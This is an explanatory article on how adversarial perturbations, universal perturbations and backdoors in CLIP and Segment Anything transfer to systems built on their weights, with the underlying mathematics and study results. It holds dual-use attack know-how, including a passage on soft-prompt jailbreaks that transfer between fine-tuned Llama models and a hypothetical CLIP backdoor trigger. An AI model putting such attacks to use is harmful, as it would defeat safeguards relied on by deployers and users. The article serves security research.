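# How weaknesses in CLIP and Segment Anything pass to the vision systems built on them

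## CLIP, Segment Anything and the systems built on them

CLIP and Segment Anything are computer vision models that anyone can download and reuse. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021, scores how well text fits an image. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta published in 2023, outlines whatever object a user points to in a picture. Both are *foundation models*, which a developer trains once on broad data and other people then use for many tasks. People use CLIP to sort photographs, search image collections and process images for some chatbots. *SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) lists medical imaging, remote sensing and the detection of camouflaged objects among the uses of SAM.

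Reuse usually means copying a model's *weights*, the numbers set by training. The most useful part to copy is the *encoder*, which turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, its *features*. A developer then adds a *head*, usually much smaller, which turns the features into an answer for one task, such as the name of a class or the outline of an organ. Systems that share an encoder may share its faults. A *descendant* of CLIP or SAM is a model that contains its weights, either unchanged or trained further. *Downstream system* is a wider term that also covers systems that only use the outputs of CLIP or SAM, or that learned from data one of them labelled.

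### How CLIP works

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Both produce lists of numbers of the same length, so a program can compare a photograph directly with a sentence. It does this using cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and equals 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs for each. They first trained a network to predict each image's caption word by word, but it learned slowly because the text people write alongside images varies so much. A simpler network that predicted only which words occur, in any order, learned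 to recognise objects three times faster. Training that network on the easier task of matching captions to images made learning another four times faster.

That question is the *contrastive* task. Suppose a training batch holds $N$ image-text pairs. Let $u_i$ be the features of image $i$ and $v_j$ those of text $j$, each scaled to length one. The score of a pairing is $s_{ij} = e^{t}\,(u_i \cdot v_j)$, the cosine similarity times a multiplier $e^t$ that CLIP learns along with its weights. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

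$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left[-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first half of $L$ measures how well CLIP picks the right text for each image from the $N$ texts. The fraction is the probability that CLIP assigns to the right text, and its negative logarithm falls to zero as that probability approaches one. The second half does the same for each text, with $N$ images to choose from. Lowering $L$ pulls the features of true pairs together and pushes those of false pairs apart. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch contains over a billion possible pairings, of which 32,768 are right.

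Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier at 100 to keep training stable. At the cap, a text with a similarity of 0.30 to an image gets about 148 times the probability of a text with a similarity of 0.25, because the multiplied scores differ by 5 and $e^5$ is about 148. A modest shift in an image's features can therefore change the answer.

To classify an image, a user writes a caption for every class, such as "A photo of a cat" and "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the caption most similar to the image. Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification because it requires no training for the new classes. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising everyday objects, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy. That matched the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images, none of which CLIP used. The wording of the captions also affects accuracy.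 The word "boxer" alone could mean a dog or an athlete, and putting class names into the template "A photo of a ..." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3%. Averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5%.

The caption features need to be computed only once, and they then act as the weights of a linear classifier on the image features. Zero-shot CLIP is therefore already an encoder with a head, though the head comes from text. Many systems built on CLIP keep its image encoder and replace that head. One reason to reuse the encoder is the computation needed to train a new one. The largest Vision Transformer version of CLIP took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors.

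### How Segment Anything works

Segmentation means deciding which pixels in an image belong to an object, and the result is a *mask*. SAM produces a mask in response to a *prompt*, which can be a click on the object, a box around it or a rough mask. It does not output a label for the object.

Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, built the model from three parts. *SurgicalSAM* (2023), which adapts SAM to surgical instruments, puts them in a compact notation, with $I$ for the image and $P$ for the prompt:

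$$F_I = E_I(I), \qquad T_P = E_P(P), \qquad M = D_M(F_I, [T_P, T_O])$$

The image encoder $E_I$ turns the image into features $F_I$, the prompt encoder $E_P$ turns the prompt into features $T_P$, and the mask decoder $D_M$ combines the two into the mask $M$. The decoder also takes a few learned vectors, $T_O$, from which it builds its output.

Nearly all the computation happens in the image encoder, a Vision Transformer that cuts an image into square patches and relates every patch to others. Before SAM's own training, the encoder learned to fill in hidden patches of images. SAM scales each image to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and the encoder returns a 64 by 64 grid with 256 numbers at each position.

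The prompt encoder is tiny by comparison. It represents a click by a code for its position plus a learned vector meaning "object" or "background", and a box by two of its corners. Segment Anything also tried text prompts, using CLIP's text encoder, so the two model families were linked from the start. The mask decoder has only two layers, each of which passes information from the image features to the prompt and back. The decoder then computes the probability that each location belongs to the object. Because a click on a shirt may mean the shirt or the person wearing it, SAM returns three masks for a single click, each with an estimate of its quality.

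The image encoder never receives the prompt, so it only has to run once per image. Each new click then needs only the lightweight prompt encoder and mask decoder, which together take about 50 milliseconds on a CPU in a web browser. This makes SAM pleasant to use interactively. But because every prompt on an image uses the same features $F_I$, an error in those features can affect every mask.

Masks are scarcer on the internet than captions, so Mintun and colleagues used SAM to help make its own training data. Annotators first clicked on objects and corrected SAM's proposals, which yielded 4.3 million masks. They then labeled less prominent objects that an automatic pass had missed, which added 5.9 million. In the last stage, which used no human annotators, a program prompted SAM with a 32 by 32 grid of points on each of 11 million images and kept the high-confidence, stable masks, 1.1 billion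 in total. Meta released this dataset, SA-1B, with the model.

### The two families up to 2026

OpenAI released CLIP's weights but not its training data. OpenCLIP, an open-source project that began in 2021, rewrote the training code, and the non-profit organisation LAION used it to train models on public data. The models' file names include their training settings. For example, LAION trained "CLIP-ViT-g-14-laion2B-s12B-b42K" on a set of two billion image-text pairs, using 12 billion examples in total, including repeats, in batches of about 42,000.

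Google's SigLIP, from 2023, replaced CLIP's loss, which scores each image's matching text relative to the other texts in the batch. In a batch of $N$ images and $N$ texts, SigLIP classifies each of the $N^2$ pairings separately as a match or not. This removes the need to sum over the whole batch and makes training easier to spread over many machines.

For Perception Encoder, Meta kept contrastive training and refined it. Vision researchers had tended to train different kinds of encoder for classification, captioning and locating objects. *Perception Encoder* (2025), by Bolya and colleagues, reports that matching images with text is enough for all three tasks, but that the best features are in the network's middle layers rather than at its output. Someone who builds on Perception Encoder may therefore want to attach a head to a middle layer.

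SAM 2 extended SAM's segmentation to video in 2024. A user clicks on an object in one frame and SAM 2 follows it through the rest. To make this possible, Ravi and colleagues added a memory. After each frame, a memory encoder condenses the predicted mask and the frame's features into a record. A memory bank holds the records from the most recent frames and from those in which the user gave a prompt. Before the decoder draws the next mask, an attention step relates the new frame's features to these records. SAM 2 also has a small head that predicts whether the object is visible, since it may pass behind other objects. On single images the memory is empty and SAM 2 works like SAM, but it is six times faster and more accurate, partly because of a new image encoder, Hiera.

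SAM 3, released in late 2025, can take a short noun phrase as its prompt. Given "yellow school bus", it outlines every yellow school bus in an image or a short video. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) split this job in two. A learned component called the presence token estimates whether the concept occurs anywhere in the image, while a set of candidate detections is used only to locate it. The final score of candidate $i$ is $s_i = \sigma(\ell_i)\cdot\sigma(p)$, where $\ell_i$ is the candidate's raw score, $p$ is the raw presence score, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The same presence score applies to every candidate for that concept in the image, so a low one reduces all their final scores. If $\sigma(\ell_i)$ is 0.9 but $\sigma(p)$ is only 0.3, the product is 0.27, and a program that keeps candidates above 0.5 discards this one, however good its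 outline.

SAM 3 takes its image and text encoders from Perception Encoder. Carion and colleagues first trained the detector, then froze the encoder and trained the video tracker on top of it, so the detector and tracker share an encoder. In March 2026 Meta released *SAM 3.1*, a drop-in replacement that tracks up to 16 objects in one pass, where SAM 3 needed a pass for each. This doubles the speed on videos with a moderate number of objects, from 16 to 32 frames per second on one H100 graphics processor.

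Model family names can be misleading about what one model inherited from another. LAION trained its OpenCLIP models from scratch, so they share CLIP's method but none of its weights. SAM, SAM 2 and SAM 3 each have a different image encoder. The later SAM models inherit design and, to a surprising extent, data from the earlier ones. Annotators used SAM to draw the first masks for SAM 2, and SAM 2 proposed the first masks for SAM 3. SAM 3's encoder was trained more like CLIP than like SAM.

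### Ways of reusing a released model

The lightest form of reuse leaves the encoder *frozen* (unchanged) and trains new parts that use its output. SurgicalSAM freezes SAM's image encoder, takes the name of an instrument instead of a click, and trains only the components that turn that name into a mask. One frozen encoder can also serve several heads. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, put a classification head and a segmentation head on one frozen copy of DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta trained without text.

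*Fine-tuning* means training the released model further on a new task, and some methods take less computation than others. An *adapter* is a small extra layer inserted between frozen ones. *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving $W + BA$. Training changes only $B$ and $A$. SAM's largest image encoder has matrices of 1,280 by 1,280, or about 1.6 million numbers each. If $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, LoRA trains 10,240 numbers per matrix, well under one per cent of the original count. SAMed, a 2023 system that outlines organs in abdominal scans, adapts SAM's image encoder this way and leaves the encoder's original weights unchanged.

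In *full fine-tuning*, training can change every weight in the encoder. FashionCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further on clothing photographs and product descriptions, and MedSAM is a version of SAM whose image encoder and mask decoder were trained further on more than a million medical images with masks. Training still starts from the released weights, and how much of the original model remains has to be measured.

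Chatbots that accept pictures often contain a CLIP-type image encoder. LLaVA, an open model from 2023, passes an image through CLIP's image encoder. A small trained layer converts the resulting features into the format that a language model uses for words, and the language model writes the reply. CLIP's weights stay frozen throughout training. The language model has no other access to the picture, so it can describe only what the features contain.

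Developers can also chain trained models together without changing their weights. SAM's early experiments with text prompts worked poorly, so Grounded SAM adds a separate detector, Grounding DINO, to find a box for "cat", and SAM turns the box into a mask. Mintun and colleagues had foreseen this use and gave a cat detector as an example. Carion and colleagues used a similar chain when they began collecting data for SAM 3, with an off-the-shelf detector supplying prompts to SAM 2. The second model in a chain has no independent check on the first, so if the detector draws its box around a dog, SAM will produce a clean mask of the dog.

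The last form of reuse is in preparing training data for other models. It is easy to overlook because the finished system may contain none of the foundation model's weights. Meta worked with Conservation X Labs and Osa Conservation to build SA-FARI, a collection of over 10,000 wildlife videos annotated with the help of SAM 3, with a mask for every animal in each frame. An animal detector trained on SA-FARI therefore depends on SAM 3 to some degree. CLIP is more often used to filter data. When LAION gathered its public image-text pairs from the web, it computed the CLIP similarity between each image and its text and discarded pairs below a threshold. OpenCLIP models trained on these sets therefore learned from pairs selected using OpenAI's CLIP, even though they share no weights with it.

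### How widely people download the weights

Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, shows how many times each was downloaded in the previous month. OpenAI's *Model Card* for ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP, showed 23,734,261 downloads in July 2026, and the one for the larger ViT-L/14 showed 6,420,782 in August. These counts vary a good deal. An earlier listing showed 28.8 million for ViT-L/14, as well as 2.44 million for FashionCLIP. Segment Anything has fewer downloads there. The three sizes of the original SAM together have about 611,000 a month. The page for Meta's *SAM 3.1* showed 79,176 in August 2026 and listed 12 fine-tuned versions.

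Download counts do not measure how many people or deployed products use a model. An automated test that fetches the file every night adds thirty downloads a month. The official counts also miss copies hosted elsewhere. LibreYOLO's *LibreSAMhuge* is a "byte for byte" copy of Meta's largest SAM, re-hosted so that the LibreYOLO software does not depend on Meta's page staying online. *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)* re-hosts a CLIP file and has no download count. The figures are good evidence that reuse is very common, but they reveal little about where it happens.

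Deploying systems built on CLIP goes against OpenAI's own advice. In both of its model cards for CLIP, OpenAI describes the model as a research output and says any deployed use, commercial or not, is out of scope. Its reason is that CLIP's performance varies so much with the choice of classes that each task needs its own testing.

### Terms for attacks

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an image, computed to make a model err. For example, a person still sees a cat in the altered photograph, but the model labels it a truck. Random noise of the same strength would rarely do this. Pulfer and colleagues call image classifiers robust, because they cope with noise and JPEG compression, but not secure. An attacker who has the model can find a perturbation by calculating whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the error, shifting every pixel slightly in the direction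 that does, and repeating. Fifty rounds are enough in Pulfer and colleagues' experiments.

The *perturbation budget*, written ε, limits how much any pixel's value may change. A common budget is 8/255, which means that on a scale from 0 to 255, a pixel with the value 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. A result reported without its budget means little, because a large enough budget would let the attacker replace the whole picture.

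In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can at most submit images and see the outputs. Black-box attackers usually work around this limit with a *surrogate*, a model they have and use in place of the target. Suppose a photo service runs an undisclosed classifier. The attacker guesses that it contains CLIP, downloads CLIP, computes a perturbation against that copy and uploads the altered photograph to the service. If the service also misclassifies the photograph, the *transfer attack* has succeeded. Released foundation models are obvious surrogates because anyone can download them. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker has only the open SAM 3 and some public datasets.

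Most perturbations are designed for one image. A *universal perturbation* is a single fixed pattern that causes errors on most images it is added to. In *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026) computed one for SAM 3 from 100 training images at a budget of 8/255. On new images from five datasets, it cut SAM 3's average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and outlining the right objects, from 59.43 to 18.73.

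A *backdoor* requires a different kind of access, because the attacker must tamper with the model or its training data before other people adopt it. For example, a doctored copy of CLIP might classify photographs correctly unless a small chequered square, the *trigger*, appears in the corner, and then match the image to "a photo of a banana". Ordinary tests will not reveal the fault, because their images do not contain the square. Checking that a download matches the published file does not help if the published file is the doctored one. Researchers measure both backdoors and perturbations by the *attack success rate*, the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the model matches 97 of 100 photographs with the square to the banana caption, the rate is 97%.

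## Why a weakness can survive fine-tuning

A descendant processes images with an encoder that someone else trained. Fine-tuning starts from the encoder's released weights and usually changes them only somewhat, so a perturbation that moves the released encoder's features a long way will often move the descendant's features too. The new head then works from the moved features and may give a wrong answer, even though the attacker knew nothing about the head or its task. The attack can fail if fine-tuning changes how the encoder responds to that perturbation, or if the head is insensitive to the direction in which the features moved.

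### An encoder with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels and the encoder is a single matrix $W$, so that the features of an image $x$ are $Wx$. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1 and picks $\delta = (0.1, 0.1)$:

$$W\delta = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 3\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\ 0.1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.7\\ 0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding $\delta$ moves the features a distance of 0.71. Within this budget, only $-\delta$ moves them as far, so an attacker who has downloaded $W$ would choose one of the two.

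Mild fine-tuning then turns $W$ into

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}3.5 & 3.2\\ 0.3 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

Every entry of $W'$ differs from the original matrix, but $\delta$ still shifts the features by $(0.67, 0.12)$. This shift has length 0.68, which is 96% of the original shift's length, even though the attacker never saw $W'$.

If fine-tuning also flips the sign of the 3.2, the two pixels' effects on the first feature nearly cancel. The shift is then $(0.03, 0.12)$, and its length is 0.12, about 17% of the original. The encoder is no safer overall, since the perturbation $(0.1, -0.1)$ moves its features by 0.67. Fine-tuning has replaced the inherited weakness with another of almost the same size, which the attacker cannot find by studying $W$. Replacing 3.2 with −3.2 is also a rank-one change, the simplest kind that LoRA can make, so the number of weights a method trains is a poor guide to whether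 an old attack will still work.

The head matters as much. Suppose $W'$ stays the same and the head has weights $(1, -1)$, so it subtracts the second feature from the first and outputs "yes" if the result is above zero. If the result for a clean image is 0.4, adding $-\delta$ to the image lowers it by 0.55, to −0.15, and the output changes to "no". A head with weights $(0, 1)$ uses only the second feature. If its result also starts at 0.4, the same perturbation lowers it by only 0.12, to 0.28, and the output is still "yes".

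The sign of the perturbation matters too. With $+\delta$ instead of $-\delta$, the first head's result would have risen to 0.95, making its correct answer more secure. An attacker who has only the encoder knows how far the features will move but not which movements will cause errors in a particular head.

### The chain rule in a deep encoder

Real encoders have many layers, and fine-tuning may change all of them. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, wrote down how those changes affect an attack. The attacker follows a gradient, which lists how much a small change to each pixel would increase some loss $\mathcal{L}$, here the distance between the clean and the attacked features. Let $J_i$ be the derivative of layer $i$, a matrix that gives the change in the layer's outputs for a small change in its inputs. By the chain rule,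 the gradient on a released encoder with $m$ layers is

$$g_{\text{released}} = \nabla\mathcal{L}\; J_m J_{m-1}\cdots J_1$$

Fine-tuning adds some update $H_i$ to the derivative of each layer. The gradient that would be best against the descendant has $J_i + H_i$ wherever the first one has $J_i$, so the gap between them is

$$g_{\text{descendant}} - g_{\text{released}} = \nabla\mathcal{L}\,\Big[(J_m + H_m)\cdots(J_1 + H_1) \;-\; J_m\cdots J_1\Big]$$

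This is Xia and colleagues' Proposition 1 in slightly simpler notation. With two layers, the bracket equals $J_2H_1 + H_2J_1 + H_2H_1$. Every term contains at least one update, so the gap is zero if the encoder stays frozen. An update in one layer is also multiplied by the derivatives of the other layers, which can amplify or shrink it.

The proposition is an identity that holds for any update, so it does not establish Xia and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning causes a great deviation in the attack. It puts no bound on the size of the gap, which could be negligible or large enough to reverse the attack. A bound needs a further assumption, for example that no update stretches a vector by more than a fraction $\eta$ of the original layer's maximum stretch. The gap is then at most $(1+\eta)^m - 1$ times the product of the length of $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ and the layers' maximum stretches.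 For the 32 blocks of SAM's largest image encoder, this factor is 0.37 when $\eta$ is 1% and 3.8 when it is 5%. At 5%, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything, because the gap could be larger than the gradient itself. Even at 1%, the bound is weaker than 0.37 suggests, because the product it multiplies is usually larger than the actual gradient.

A large gap does not always weaken the attack. Xia and colleagues' attack uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient and moves every pixel by the same amount. If fine-tuning doubled the derivative of the last layer and changed nothing else, the gap would be as large as the original gradient, but the attacker would produce exactly the same image. The formula also leaves out one source of difference, because it evaluates both sets of derivatives at the descendant's intermediate features, whereas the attacker has only the released model's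 features.

An attack computed on SAM loses more of its effect on some descendants than on others. Xia and colleagues measured how far such perturbations moved features in SAM and in three descendants. With a standard attack, the features moved much less in descendants that segment organs in CT scans or shadows in photographs than in SAM. In a descendant that finds camouflaged animals, they moved almost as far as in SAM. The shadow and camouflage models both add adapters to SAM's largest encoder, so the method of fine-tuning alone cannot explain the difference. Xia and colleagues point to the task, since camouflaged animals appear in natural photographs and outlining them resembles SAM's original task. They also built an attack that adds random noise to the gradient to imitate the unknown fine-tuning updates, and it lost less of its effect on the descendants.

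### When moved features change the answer

For a linear head, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved how far features can move before the answer is at risk. Let $g(x)$ be the features of image $x$, $w_j$ the head's weights for class $j$, and $f_j(x)$ the score it gives that class. If the head chooses class $y$ for the clean image, a perturbation $\delta$ cannot change the choice as long as

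$$\lVert g(x+\delta) - g(x)\rVert \;\le\; \min_{j\ne y}\frac{|f_y(x) - f_j(x)|}{\lVert w_y - w_j\rVert}$$

The right-hand side is the distance from the clean features to the nearest point where the head would change its answer. In the two-pixel example, that distance is 0.28 for the head $(1, -1)$ and 0.4 for the head $(0, 1)$. The shift of 0.68 exceeds both distances, but only the first head gives a wrong answer. Meeting the condition therefore guarantees that a head's answer won't change, but a head that fails it may still answer correctly.

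Nern and colleagues tested this on encoders that had gone through *adversarial training*, in which a model learns to resist attacks by training on attacked images. They took one such encoder, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-100, and trained a linear head on top of it to recognize the ten classes of a similar dataset, CIFAR-10. Under attack, the classifier still got 42.2% of images right. Only 13.4% of images met the condition, but the classifier withstood the attack on all of them.

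The theorem thus shows that a stable encoder can protect the linear heads built on it. It does not follow that an unstable encoder endangers its heads, which is roughly what inherited weakness would require. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) comes closer to showing this, with a proof about a simplified mathematical model of images and networks. In that model, ordinary pre-training can produce an encoder whose best head for clean images is vulnerable to small perturbations, while suitable adversarial pre-training passes robustness on. The result for ordinary pre-training shows that it could produce some encoders with this flaw, but not how many real encoders have it.

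Nern and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies once fine-tuning changes the encoder. Full fine-tuning of an encoder adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 cut accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 42.2% to 3.9%. Full fine-tuning of an encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet raised that accuracy from 15.8% to 38.4%. The encoder's stability before fine-tuning did not predict the result. Much of the ImageNet encoder's gain may come from image size, since CIFAR-10's small images had to be enlarged for it and then looked unlike its training images.

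Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, studied the question on a larger scale, with 352 classifiers built on 21 public encoders. Their simplest attack used only the encoder, repeatedly adjusting an image to lower the cosine similarity between its features and those of the clean original. It was nearly as successful as an attack with full access to the classifier. They also attacked each classifier with images crafted against other classifiers built on the same encoder. These attacks worked far better when the developer had trained only a new head than after full fine-tuning, as one would expect if updating the encoder makes transferred attacks less effective.

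Two of Arakelyan and colleagues' comparisons are weaker than they appear. First, their attack using the encoder's weights easily beat a black-box attack, but they limited the black-box attack to ten queries per image, though they say such methods need between 1,000 and 100,000. They also report that having the encoder's weights helps an attacker at least as much as knowing everything about a classifier except its weights. But to simulate the attacker without the weights, they used surrogate models built from the same public encoder as the targets. Both attackers therefore had the encoder's weights, so the result shows only that also knowing details such as the dataset and the depth of the head adds little.

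### What perturbations exploit

Why do encoders react so strongly to changes that people can hardly see? The answer affects how often unrelated models should fail on the same image. An influential explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image:

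$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} \; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A *non-robust feature* is useful but fails this second test. Ordinary training optimizes a model for accuracy on clean images, so it does not favor robust features.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed training photographs from CIFAR-10 until a standard classifier assigned each one to another class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", with only the perturbation to support the label. When the new labels were random, new classifiers trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs. In a harder version, all pictures of one class received the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on the visible content would learn the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing and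 95.3% for normal training. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class.

Attacks transfer between models that share no weights because networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that disturbs those features will fool both models. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network architectures. The architectures that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also fooled most often by perturbations made against the original network.

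Other researchers have questioned what non-robust features are and whether they explain every attack. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and so are closely connected to robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features are less useful than natural ones because a model cannot learn good general representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that attacks can have other causes. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built perturbations that did not transfer to other models and could not be used to train a new classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term *adversarial bugs* for such attacks, which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

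A more recent account attributes adversarial vulnerability to *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. Each feature then overlaps slightly with many others. Suppose the feature for "cat" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 40 other features. An ordinary picture might activate three of them at full strength, adding 0.15 to "cat", and the network can learn a threshold of 0.2 to suppress that. An attacker who activates all 40 at a strength of only 0.2 adds 0.4, which exceeds the threshold. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes this mechanism and adds that the effect compounds from layer to layer. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports experiments that produced it in small models and in vision transformers,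 where the arrangement of the features helped predict which attacks would transfer. Those experiments show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary.

A model built on the weights of CLIP or Segment Anything can inherit any of these weaknesses, because copying the weights copies the non-robust features, the blind spots and the overlaps. The explanations differ on whether an attack will also work on models that did not copy the weights. Those models should resist an attack that exploits a blind spot in one set of weights, but many of them will fail if the attack exploits patterns in photographs or overlaps that similar training data produces.

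### Telling inheritance from coincidence

A shared failure alone does not prove inheritance. For example, SAM's three sizes have separate weights, and none was derived from another. Xia and colleagues used the middle model to craft perturbations for 500 images, then measured each model's mean IoU, a score out of 100 for how well predicted masks overlap the true ones. The middle model scored 4.03, the smallest 21.11 and the largest 25.10. They give no scores for clean images, but the largest model scored 34.96 when the perturbations were crafted on the smallest one, so the choice of model for crafting them clearly mattered. If the largest model had been a product built on the middle one, the same scores might have been mistaken for evidence of inheritance.

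A weakness is inherited if the system would have had less of it, or none, without the foundation model. The natural test is to build the system both ways and compare. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) did this for seven image collections. For each, they trained one network from scratch and fine-tuned another, of the same architecture, that had been pre-trained on ImageNet. On photographs of pets, the fully fine-tuned network reached 89.78% accuracy and the one trained from scratch 60.62%. Under an attack with a very small budget (ε = 0.5, evidently out of 255), the fine-tuned network fell to 15.7%, while the one trained from scratch fell only to 40.23%. A pre-trained network given only a new head fell to 3.38%.

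These white-box attacks were tailored to each network, so they show that the fine-tuned networks were more fragile, but not that they shared the original network's weakness. To test that, Zhang and colleagues computed a universal perturbation on the ImageNet network and added it to images from the new tasks. It clearly lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but hardly affected those trained from scratch. Consistent with this, on most of the collections, the fully fine-tuned network's features were more similar to the ImageNet network's than to those of the network trained from scratch on the same task.

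Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuned networks became more fragile the further the new task was from ImageNet. They attacked the fine-tuned networks directly, while Xia and colleagues reused perturbations computed on the released SAM and found that these lost more of their effect on tasks unlike SAM's own. Both results can hold because resisting an old perturbation doesn't protect a network from a new one. The two-pixel encoder with the flipped sign, for example, resists the old perturbation but is vulnerable to a new one.

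The opposite control keeps the target and changes the surrogate, the model used to compute the attack. If an attack computed on CLIP succeeds because the target contains CLIP, an encoder with the same architecture but different training should be a worse surrogate. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) made this comparison using an encoder trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They found that CLIP was a much stronger surrogate against systems built on CLIP, and they attribute this to the CLIP encoder better exposing the non-robust features those systems rely on.

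Neither control is enough by itself. Fine-tuned networks may be fragile to perturbations from any source, and would then do worse than networks trained from scratch even if they shared nothing with the surrogate. CLIP may also be a good surrogate for attacking all kinds of models, including those not built on it. Separating these effects takes four measurements. The figures below are invented, and each is the percentage-point drop in accuracy that an attack causes.

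| Attack computed on | Target built on CLIP | Target built without CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60 | 25 |
| Same architecture, other training | 20 | 15 |

The bottom row shows that targets built on CLIP are 5 points more fragile in general, and the right-hand column shows that CLIP is a better surrogate by 10 points even against targets not built on it. Adding these two effects to the 15 points that any attack achieves gives an expected drop of 30 points. The remaining 30 of the 60 points depend on the attacker and the target both using CLIP. Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of target with a universal perturbation from one surrogate, and Hu and colleagues tested several surrogates on targets that all use CLIP, so each study fills only part of this table.

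Even with the full table, we cannot separate the effect of copied weights from the effect of copied training methods. Separating them requires another surrogate that shares only CLIP's training method, such as an OpenCLIP model. Hu and colleagues label the CLIP encoders in their comparison as trained on LAION's data. If an attack computed on such a surrogate succeeds against a target that contains OpenAI's weights, that is evidence of similar training.

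When an attack on one model's internal features also works on another model, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Two encoders trained separately may both represent dogs, but nothing makes them use the same feature directions, so a perturbation applied directly to the features of one should not work on the other. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested this idea on language models using *soft prompts*, vectors that an attacker feeds into the model in place of words to make it comply with requests it would normally refuse. These attacks did not transfer between independently trained models. They transferred consistently between versions of one Llama model fine-tuned on different datasets, and many worked as well on the second version as on the version they were made for. The features of the fine-tuned versions had remained very closely aligned.

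## Adversarial images made with CLIP against the models built on it

In 2024, Hu and colleagues ran the first broad test of whether an attacker who has only CLIP can fool the systems built on it. Earlier attacks that used CLIP had mostly targeted CLIP itself or other foundation models. Hu and colleagues attacked more than 20 systems. Over half do *open-vocabulary segmentation*, labelling every pixel with whichever classes the user names. The others draw boxes around objects, write captions or answer questions about pictures. The attacker could not query the targets or look inside them, and could change each pixel by at most 8/255.

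The attack compares the clean and the altered picture inside CLIP's image encoder, at every layer and patch by patch. Let $f_{l,p}$ be the features of patch $p$ at layer $l$ for the clean picture, and $f'_{l,p}$ those for the altered one. The attacker looks for the perturbation that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l}\sum_{p} \frac{f_{l,p}\cdot f'_{l,p}}{\lVert f_{l,p}\rVert\,\lVert f'_{l,p}\rVert}$$

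Each term is the cosine similarity between a patch's clean and attacked features, which falls from 1 towards −1 as the attacked features turn away from the clean ones. CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder splits a standard image into 196 patches and adds a *class token* that gathers information about the whole image. With 197 tokens in each of 12 layers, the sum has 2,364 terms. None of them involves a label or the target's task.

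Some earlier attacks tried to move an image's features as far as possible, but this can change their length, which has no effect on how CLIP matches images with text. CLIP uses only cosine similarity, which depends on direction. For example, doubling a patch's features from (3, 4) to (6, 8) moves them a distance of 5, but their cosine similarity with the original features is still 1. The segmentation system CAT-Seg scored 46.17 mean IoU on clean images. An attack that maximised distance lowered this to 27.25, minimising one cosine similarity for all the patches together lowered it to 12.07, and minimising it for each patch separately lowered it to 4.23.

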